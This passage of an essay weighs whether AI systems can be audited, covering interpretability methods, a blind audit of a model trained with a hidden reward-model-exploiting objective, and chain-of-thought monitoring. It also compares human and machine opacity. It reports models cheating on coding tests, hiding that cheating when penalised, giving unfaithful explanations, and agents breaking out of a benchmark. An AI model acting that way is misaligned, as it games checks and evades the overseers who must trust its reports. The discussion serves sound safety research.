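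The programmers also wrote seL4 with the proof in mind, which nobody does when training a neural network. Klein was doubtful about extending the method to AI, but he went too far when he said, in an interview that Yampolskiy quotes, that if people want a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". A good counterexample is seL4. If engineers configure it correctly, a program running on top of it cannot touch the memory of the programs next to it, however unexpectedly that program behaves. The program can still give a patient bad advice through a channel it has permission to use.

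## How far people can inspect the inside of a model

Nobody can write an exact specification for good medical advice, but people can still try to audit how a model arrives at the advice it gives. According to the argument from complexity, such an audit is impossible for AI systems. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, have audited small parts of models and some individual answers, though the value of these audits depends largely on what they miss.

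### Recording activity and naming it

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run the model on an input and record all of its *activations*, the numbers its units output. A customer who only exchanges text with the model over the internet can't see any of them. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) distinguishes this lack of access from a lack of understanding, noting that biologists have had the full wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. Goodfire, an American startup that studies the insides of models, similarly argues in *On optimism for interpretability* that people can record everything and that the hard part is interpreting the record.

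A record also covers only the inputs people have run, which are a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. To say anything about the rest, researchers have to work out what the parts of the network do.

Researchers look for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to something people can name, such as French text or a bug in a computer program. Features are harder to identify because a neuron (another word for a unit) doesn't always correspond to just one. Early studies found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, including one in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons.

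If that is right, researchers have to untangle the activations first. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns a long list of patterns d₁, d₂, and so on, and rewrites the activations a as

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e

Nearly all the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are zero for any given word, which is what "sparse" means. Researchers name a pattern by reading the texts in which it is strongest. The last term, e, is the error, the part of the activity that the named patterns don't reproduce.

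Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations with a large error. Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The features left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Variance is a poor guide to behaviour, because a small part of the activity can matter a lot. Leo Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, measured the effect on behaviour directly by replacing activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

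The names given to features can also mislead. Researchers have fitted sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, and some common measures fail to distinguish the resulting features from those of trained networks. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Chris Olah, who helped found the field, has said that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

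### Testing causes and tracing paths

A feature can be active every time a model behaves a certain way without contributing to that behaviour, so researchers change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge.

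Forcing a feature to an extreme shows what it can do, which may differ from what it ordinarily does. Switching a feature off can make it look irrelevant even when it is important, because other parts of the network may compensate. Researchers also usually change only one or a few features at a time, and 34 million features form nearly 600 trillion pairs, too many to test them all.

The most complete kind of inspection traces a path from the input to the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activated features related to Texas, which combined with features related to capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model produced "Sacramento". This audit covered a single answer, and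 the result of the swap is hard to explain unless the traced path is roughly right.

However, the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They traced a substitute model, in which more readable parts replace some of the original ones. Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues report in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that their best substitute chose the same next token as the original in about half of cases. To study a particular answer, they add corrections that make the substitute's numbers match the original's, but nobody can interpret those corrections. The trace also doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on at each step, because the researchers take that choice as given.

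In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues traced paths through a model's own neurons instead. They found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features from sparse autoencoders, so researchers may not need the second network, which introduces errors.

Inspection is also slow. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a person needed a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words. Wiener worried that people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished its task, which would nearly always happen at that speed. AI tools can do some of the reading faster, but then people have to rely on those tools.

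### A blind audit

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether inspection works when the inspectors don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to have the hidden objective of doing whatever *reward models* rate highly. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training, and they make mistakes that a language model can exploit. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing such mistakes, for instance that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits.

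Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only exchange text with the model, and it failed. The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke odd behaviour.

This is good evidence that people can find a hidden objective without understanding most of a model. It is weaker evidence for inspecting activations in particular, because the fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and the data alone might have been enough. The objective was also planted, and extra training on a narrow subject can leave conspicuous traces in a model's activations, even on unrelated text. An objective that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find. Since all four teams examined the same model,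 which had a hidden objective, the exercise gives no estimate of how often a team would report one in a model that had none.

### What a model is ready to say

Researchers can use a newer method to look for concepts that a model is close to putting into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) call it the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A *Jacobian* is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. In *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, Bownds (2026) describes the lens as measuring the average effect of activations, across many contexts, on what the model eventually writes. An inspector can therefore look for a concept before the model has written anything about it.

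Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this part with processes that go unnoticed, such as adjusting one's posture. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists known for the workspace theory, discussed the work with Lindsey over several rounds before it appeared. They report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. This outside criticism is useful, but it isn't the same as someone repeating the experiments.

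How much lies outside the J-space matters more for verification than whether the J-space resembles a workspace. According to the technology company Apolo, the J-space accounts for only a few percent of the variance in the activations. Those few percent may well include much of what an inspector wants to know, such as a plan the model is working through. But the method selects for what the model could put into words, so it could miss harmful processing that the model never comes close to putting into words, much as people can't report how they keep their balance.

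### Whether the black box is easier to open than feared

*AI's black box may not be so black after all* (van Rooyen, November 2026) reported a claim that AI models are easier to inspect than people had feared, along with South African experts' warning that the findings are unverified. The claim comes from an essay that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, published on 15 October. He also helped write the 2020 paper that made famous a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

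In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now thinks he and his colleagues misread the neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It responds to a V shape that the two share. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. Cammarata argues that most neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things started with one thing and expanded from there. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and mostly skip untangling them.

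In 2023, his project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a recent language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative responses) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*, this doesn't mean that understanding rose from 1.7% to 90%. The models, the tools and the standard for counting a neuron as understood all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, and Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in that model have one main meaning. A sample of that size should be accurate to within about four percentage points. The bigger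 uncertainty is what counts as one meaning, which Cammarata admits depends on the threshold chosen.

In a technical companion published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. So for ordinary text, the model seems to rely mostly on a few strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

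Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron responds to, and tested the descriptions. Using a description, another model could distinguish passages in which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy. If a neuron responds to Colorado, hardly any random passage will seem to match, so passages about Utah would better show whether the description is exact. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and filled in its strong responses from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way.

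These results make it more plausible that people can learn what individual neurons do, but they are still far from letting anyone audit a model's decision. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, as reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because they measure different things, just as someone could know 90% of the words in a legal code and still not know how a court would rule under it.

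Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks people may work out part of a neuron's role but will struggle to be sure they haven't missed the rest, Hindustan Times reported. In the article's example, a neuron that detects pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. Nanda also thinks Cammarata is too quick to count neurons as having a single meaning, and called his essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nobody had peer-reviewed the essay when Head Topics reported on it, and Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis. The essay and its companion both come from a company whose business is interpretability, so independent replication would be very useful.

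Horvitz and West warned in June 2026 that understanding of AI systems is falling behind their capabilities. Cammarata finds that bigger models have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and this gives some reason to think that size won't make the problem worse. But his essay does little to show that understanding can keep pace with capabilities. Seven years after OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in 2019, researchers are still estimating how many of its neurons have one main meaning, while companies replace frontier models within months.

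### Written reasoning as a second window

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike activations, these steps are in ordinary language, so a person or another model can read them without special tools.

Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. First, the model may need to write it. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more steps than that has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. Second, models tend to write down what they are doing even when they don't have to.

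In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. The model had often written explicitly in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat.

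For easier tasks, neither the text nor a later explanation need match the computation. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. (People often give wrong accounts of their own reasons too.)

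In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. An auditor who read only the reasoning would usually have missed what decided the answer. The models could easily use the hints without writing anything down, though, so the results don't contradict the claim that long calculations have to leave a written trace.

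Training can also make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues therefore call monitorability fragile. They list other ways to lose it, such as new designs that let models reason at length without writing any text, and recommend that developers measure it and publish the results. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had decreased in GPT-6 Astra, its latest flagship model. A monitor that worked well on an earlier model may therefore catch less on a new one, so developers need to measure monitorability again for each new model.

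### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a fallacy

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, thinks that critics pay too much attention to the computation itself. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), he argues that no system is wholly inscrutable, because somebody built or deployed it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough. Other people can examine that purpose, the design documents, the assumptions, the tests and the outcomes. When they can't, he thinks it is usually because someone with power over the system has withheld the records or never made any.

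Kroll borrows his standard from fields such as aviation, where engineers start with properties that must always hold. For example, if moving a control must always move part of the wing, they may install several motors in case one fails. People can check this reasoning without following every signal in the aircraft. By contrast, he thinks explaining a single output is of limited use and warns that the explanation can be a "just-so" story.

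He gives the example of a credit model that learns that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay their loans. Nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, so a competent review should reject the model, however strong the correlation. Reviewers can see this without tracing an individual decision, but they have to know that the model uses clothing. They can easily find that out if clothing is on a list of inputs. However, a language model that reads applicants' letters might infer their wealth from their vocabulary, and this wouldn't appear in any design document.

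Kroll's argument works well for systems with a narrow purpose and a short list of inputs, but less well for frontier models. A developer's records show what the company wanted and how it trained the model, but the worry is that training produced something other than what the company wanted. Henry mentions that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a benchmark and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Everybody involved knew what the benchmark was for, but that didn't tell them what the agents would do.

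Kroll accepts that learning systems are hard to understand mechanically, but he argues that deploying one without adequate testing is a choice, and that we should call it malpractice by the people in charge. This is a good reply to Weizenbaum's complaint that nobody answers for what a machine does, though knowing whom to blame doesn't let us predict what the system will do next. The blind audit gives Kroll some support, because the training data is the sort of record he wants people to examine, and every team that had it succeeded.

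### Refuting safety and establishing it

A partial inspection can show that a model has a hidden objective much more easily than it can show that the model has none. To rule out hidden objectives, an inspector needs good reason to think that there are none anywhere in the model, including the parts that nobody can read.

A feature labelled "deception" may also be active when the model summarises a spy novel, so finding it active is weak evidence of deception. To refute a claim that the model is safe, an inspector has to show that the feature contributes to harmful behaviour, either by changing the feature and observing the effect or by provoking the behaviour in a test. The inspector doesn't have to explain the rest of the model.

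A clean result is also evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the inspection was to find a problem if there was one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that inspectors would find such an objective three times out of four and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance falls to just under 3%. If they would find it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%. Nobody knows the detection rate for objectives that arise on their own in a frontier model, and it could be lower if the model recognises tests.

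Cryptographic theory shows that a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find. If the model's maker may be dishonest, a clean result therefore can't rule out such behaviour. The theory doesn't imply that ordinary training produces it, and an inspector who trusts the maker can reasonably worry more about the share of the model that current tools can't interpret.

Inspection can better support narrower claims. Lindsey and colleagues gave good evidence that a model's answer about Dallas depended on a representation of Texas. An auditor could show in the same way that a particular loan decision depended on the applicant's income. But to show that no decision will ever depend on the applicant's religion, the auditor would have to rule out every path by which religion could influence a decision, and current methods satisfactorily explain only a minority of individual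 answers.

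## Whether human minds are any easier to check

Nobody could rule out every such path in a human loan officer either. A bank can ask her why she refused an application, but it can't see whether the reason she gives produced the decision. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are.

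### The double-standard argument

In 2018, a House of Lords committee on AI wrote that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this means delaying the use of neural networks. No one asks judges or loan officers, whose decisions can also substantially affect someone's life, to describe how their own brains work.

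Zerilli and colleagues use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways to explain behaviour. The *physical stance* explains it by physics and chemistry, the *design stance* by how a system's parts work together, and the *intentional stance* by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she overspent last week and is saving for a house, those reasons explain her decision to her friends, who would have no use for a description of her neurons. People justify their decisions this way both at home and in court, so Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms' decisions should be explained this way too. A program that estimates a driver's risk of an accident might list the factors that counted most, such as age and the number of trips at night, or state what would have to change for the estimate to be lower. They support a legal right to an explanation, but they don't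 think it should require examining the system's internal workings.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts the argument in two premises:

1. When opaque AI systems make decisions, they are no less transparent than people are.
2. If so, critics are wrong to demand more transparency from these systems.

This is blunter than the original, which claims only that at least some proposals for explainable AI set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful. But it separates the question of how transparent people are, which is one for psychologists, from the question of whether it is enough for AI to be equally transparent.

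### What people know about their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed earlier research on how well people can report what influenced them, and added several small experiments of their own. In the best known, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

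In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions, one of which asked them to name a detergent. Memorising "ocean-moon" made them more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, the expected answer rose from 10% to 20% of responses. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but when asked why they had said Tide, they gave other reasons, such as their mother using it or liking the box.

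Nisbett and Wilson also describe an older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to reach at once. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even after persistent questioning, just under a third said the hint had helped. Some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead.

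Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain themselves are mostly working out what would plausibly have influenced someone in their situation, rather than observing their own thinking. In one test, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some of them without a passage about a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving they found the extract, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read the version without it predicted nearly the same pattern of effects, so the readers' reports about themselves contained almost nothing that an outsider couldn't have guessed.

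This account also implies that people are often right about their reasons, when the real influence is conspicuous and plausible. A loan officer who refuses an applicant with no income probably knows why. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in ordinary life.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment, because it concerned the causes of a decision, not the process of deciding, which people may be able to observe quite well. That may be right, but it doesn't help much with checking decisions. Someone who suspects a loan officer of bias wants to know what caused the officer's decisions, including causes the officer never noticed.

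More worryingly, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) found that people can sincerely explain a choice they never made. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% counting every sign that they had noticed, including what they said in interviews afterwards. They were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different.

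Some participants gave reasons that can't have been the real ones, praising a feature that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Other answers evidently came from the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph. Raters who didn't know which trials were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and swapped choices.

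Johansson said that interviews afterwards ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the swaps but were too embarrassed to say so, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. But in a later experiment by other researchers, people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable, so trust in the experimenter probably explains part of the effect. The choice was also trivial, since participants didn't have to live with the photograph. A judge would surely notice if the defendant she had acquitted were swapped for another. Still, the original team got similar results with products people buy. When they secretly switched samples of jam or tea, tasters caught no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

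The experiment shows that a listener can't tell people's false reasons from their true ones by how they sound, which makes it hard to audit a person by asking questions. It doesn't show that people's reasons are usually false.

AI models seem to have much the same trouble. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and slightly under a third of Maier's subjects mentioned theirs. The two tests differ too much for the similar figures to mean much, but they give little reason to think that people are far better at reporting what influenced them. In later experiments, people described their thinking after finishing each task, and on every task they forgot or made up a substantial part of it. A model's chain of thought, written before the answer, may likewise be a better guide to its reasoning than an explanation it gives later.

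### The feeling of understanding other people

If people are this opaque, why do their decisions seem easier to follow than an algorithm's? Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, in *The Human Black-Box* (2022), tested the idea that the difference is partly an illusion. In three experiments with about 400 people each, they asked participants how well they understood the way a judge assesses a prisoner's risk of reoffending, a recruiter evaluates a video interview or a radiologist diagnoses osteoarthritis from a scan. Other participants rated their understanding of an algorithm that did the same job. Half of each group first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to show people how little they know. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

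| Task | Human, no explanation first | Algorithm, no explanation first | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People who hadn't tried to explain the process felt they understood the human much better than the AI system. Those who had tried gave lower ratings for both, but the difference was far greater for the human. In two of the three tasks, they rated their understanding of the human only slightly higher than that of the AI system.

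Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this partly to *projection*, in which people imagine how they would make the decision and assume that the judge does something similar. In a fourth experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to assess the risk of reoffending and others that it is very difficult. Among those told it was easy, confidence that they understood the judge fell by 1.38 points when they had to explain the process, compared with 0.72 points for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, confidence fell by only 0.48 points for the judge, which wasn't reliably different from the 0.91 for the algorithm. In a fifth experiment, participants who first listed ways they differed from a radiologist no longer overrated their understanding of radiologists more than their understanding of algorithms.

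These experiments measured participants' confidence and didn't compare their explanations with what judges do, so they don't show how well people understand judges. The participants also had no information about how either decision-maker worked, and Bonezzi and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations might reduce the illusion or make it worse. Projection can still help people predict decisions. If you would be reluctant to release a man who threatened his last victim, a judge probably would be too. How well projection works depends on how alike you and the judge or algorithm are.

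Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that holding inscrutable but more accurate algorithms to a higher standard than people might harm society. As a commentary in The Psychologist pointed out, this argument depends heavily on whether the algorithms are more accurate. That requires separate evidence for hiring, medicine and sentencing, and a judge's opacity is not evidence that an algorithm is more accurate.

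### Two cases for asking more of algorithms

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh accept that people are opaque but defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. The first is when a design fault causes the harm. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. An explanation from the intentional stance is that the plane's stability system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This is accurate but useless for preventing the next crash. A much more helpful explanation is that the system relied heavily on one sensor, which had failed, and that the designers could have made it tolerate such a failure.

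Günther and Kasirzadeh grant that design can matter in explaining people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, they don't have a reason for it, and we would explain the shouting by the disorder. But we often can't explain human actions this way, because we don't know enough about how the brain produces beliefs and intentions. We often can explain what an algorithm does by its design. We can also change an algorithm far more easily than a brain, which makes us more responsible for what it does. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that a higher standard for algorithms should be the default, though the drawbacks of meeting it could justify a lower one.

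The example suits written software better than neural networks. Investigators could read the design of the stability system and find that it depended on one sensor. They would learn far less about how a neural network decides by reading about its layers and training procedure. So the argument supports a duty for developers to disclose what they know and to choose readable designs when they can, but it doesn't show that they could explain a trained network's decisions if they tried.

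Their second argument covers systems that work properly but have no beliefs or reasons that anyone could state. Suppose a network decides whether a photograph contains a dog, and one of the decisive factors is

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour value of a pixel. No ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs, corresponds to this quantity. We could invent an approximate explanation in familiar terms, but we would have no way to check that it matched what the network does, and it might mislead us about the next photograph. Dennett's own test is whether attributing beliefs to a system lets people predict its behaviour reliably. When it doesn't, there is no intentional explanation to give, and Günther and Kasirzadeh think that we have to fall back on the design.

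This seems right for their dog classifier but doubtful for language models. If someone tells a chatbot that he is allergic to peanuts and then asks for a recipe, we can usually predict the answer by treating the chatbot as though it believed him and wanted to avoid harming him. The argument also depends on how much of a network is hard to describe, which researchers still dispute. Where a network does compute with quantities like the one above, an account of its design would consist of more such quantities. That may be a good reason not to use the network for sentencing people, but the account would not explain a defendant's sentence to him.

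Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, but don't develop, a reason unrelated to opacity. People have a right to privacy that protects them from some intrusive kinds of transparency, and machines may not. An employer who could read a recruiter's thoughts shouldn't do so, but there is no obvious similar objection to an auditor recording everything inside a model.

### What the person affected is owed

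Some objections to black boxes would apply even if the decisions were excellent. A defendant might be owed *due consideration* as well as a correct sentence, meaning that whoever decides takes the relevant facts about him into account as reasons. A judge who adopts a black box's score can't tell which facts about him counted, so she seems not to have considered him properly, even if the score is accurate.

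But judges also adopt the opinions of psychiatrists whose reasoning they can't follow. If a judge wrongs a defendant by relying on reasoning the judge can't follow, then relying on the psychiatrist's report wrongs him too, as does most reliance on experts. A defender of the argument could answer that a judge may delegate the job of considering the defendant to someone able to do it. The psychiatrist met the defendant, heard his history and weighed it, so someone considered him even though the judge can't retrace the steps. A program that computes a score may not consider him at all, in which case the judge hasn't delegated the job to anyone able to do it.

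I don't think this answer depends much on opacity. Anyone could follow a formula that adds up six facts about the defendant, but it wouldn't consider him either.

The answer also assumes that the psychiatrist actually weighed what the defendant told her. Nisbett and Wilson give some reason to doubt this. They showed students an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and who acted either warm or cold. Students who saw the cold version disliked him, and most found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating. They insisted that these traits had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the traits irritating. A psychiatrist who dislikes a defendant could just as sincerely misdescribe what she considered. Courts can at least question her, and her profession can hold her to account, but these safeguards are not evidence of how she reached her opinion.

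*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that opaque decisions undermine the autonomy of the people they affect. Someone who doesn't know why a bank refused her a loan can't tell whether to pay off a debt, change jobs or try another bank. The argument applies just as well to a human loan officer who won't explain her decision or who gives the wrong reason for it.

Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that transparency is the wrong thing to ask for. They think fairness, trust and people's ability to contest decisions depend more on *justifiability*, an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. This is close to Moor's view that a good justification counts no matter what produced it. Justifiability works less well when informed people could defend more than one answer. Suppose a bank rejects a woman because her income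 is low, but accepts a man with the same income because his job is secure, even though her job is just as secure. Each decision has a respectable justification, and only comparing them suggests that something else made the difference.

### Familiar and unfamiliar minds

Hill grants for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but rejects the second premise. He thinks the important difference is what the opaque part might contain. He cites the fear, associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a powerful AI system might fulfil its instructions in some strange way, turning the universe into paper clips. Hill argues that no human decision-maker would choose this, however little we know about how people decide, though he doesn't claim that an AI system will. Showing that AI can explain itself as well as people can therefore doesn't address the worry. A system that produces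 plausible explanations after the fact might even be more dangerous, since its explanations could hide whatever would otherwise alarm us.

Hill makes the same argument about discrimination. Zerilli and colleagues reply to worries about biased algorithms that people are biased too. Hill thinks this is a good answer if AI is racist only in the ways that people are, which tend to be predictable, but AI might also invent new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them.

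Hill therefore proposes comparing how stable, uniform and safe the opaque processes are. Human ones evolved slowly, in similar environments, and are much the same from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. He would apply the same standard to humans. If new kinds of human appeared as rapidly, with minds as varied and perhaps as indifferent to other people, he thinks we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either.

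Each comparison is less one-sided than Hill suggests. A particular model with fixed weights is more stable than a judge, who gets tired, ages and changes her mind, although the model's developer may replace it within months. Copies of one model are also more uniform than any two judges. Human opacity isn't especially safe. People start wars for reasons they misunderstand, and racism has been both stable and widespread. Hill can still fairly say that people know roughly what to fear from human minds.

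Hill's claim about varied data also fits some systems better than others. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it shared between models. A model that grades essays has probably learned ideas of clarity and relevance that a teacher would recognise, while a network trained only on transaction records has not been exposed to them. This is a reason to expect language models to be less alien than Hill fears.

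But the same training makes their explanations harder to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, when it had used a different method. That explanation is common in textbooks, so the model could have given it whatever method it used. A person's familiar explanation is some evidence of a familiar process, because the people who taught her to describe carrying the one also taught her to do it. A language model can learn to describe a method without using it. This was harmless here because the sum was correct, but a model could also give a familiar explanation for refusing a loan when the actual cause was unfamiliar.

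In one respect, models are much easier to investigate than people. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced, because they couldn't wipe a shopper's memory and let her choose again with the stockings in a different order. With a model, researchers can submit the same loan application a thousand times and change only the applicant's name, without the model remembering the earlier copies. A human loan officer would soon notice the repetition. So although people start out knowing far more about human minds than about models, they can learn about a particular model faster than about a particular person.

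Hill concludes that AI should meet a higher standard of transparency, but he allows that there might be no relevant difference if there were one kind of opaque AI that changed as slowly as people do and we had observed it for a long time. Long observation would then make up for the missing transparency. His three criteria therefore support asking for more evidence about AI than about people, and looking inside the system is only one way to get it.

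A hospital can be better placed relying on a radiologist than on an AI system, even if it has equal access to their reasons. Suppose that both call a scan cancerous, both point to the same irregular edge, and both give a false explanation one time in five. When the radiologist's explanation is false, the true cause is probably something the hospital has seen in other radiologists, such as fatigue or the influence of a colleague's earlier report, and it can arrange rest breaks or a second reading. When the AI system's explanation is false, the true cause might be a faint mark left by the scanner in the cancer ward. No radiologist would diagnose cancer from that, so nobody would think to look for it until the hospital bought a new scanner and the system's diagnoses got worse.

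## What testing and a track record can show

A hospital can discover that a diagnostic system relies on a mark left by one scanner, even if no one there understands how the system works. It can run the system on scans from a different machine and compare the diagnoses with the patients' biopsies. People came to rely on several medicines through similar tests, without knowing how the medicines worked.

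### Medicines that nobody could explain

The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Psychiatrists still prescribe it to stabilise mood, though why it works is still uncertain. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s. Researchers have identified some of the proteins in nerve cells that these drugs act on, but they cannot fully explain how this makes a person unconscious.

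An anaesthetic hardly needs a trial, because doctors can see that it works when a patient sleeps through an amputation. Lithium does need one, because mania comes and goes by itself. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or a comparison treatment, which makes the two groups alike in other respects. If many more patients do well on the drug, the drug is probably the reason, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

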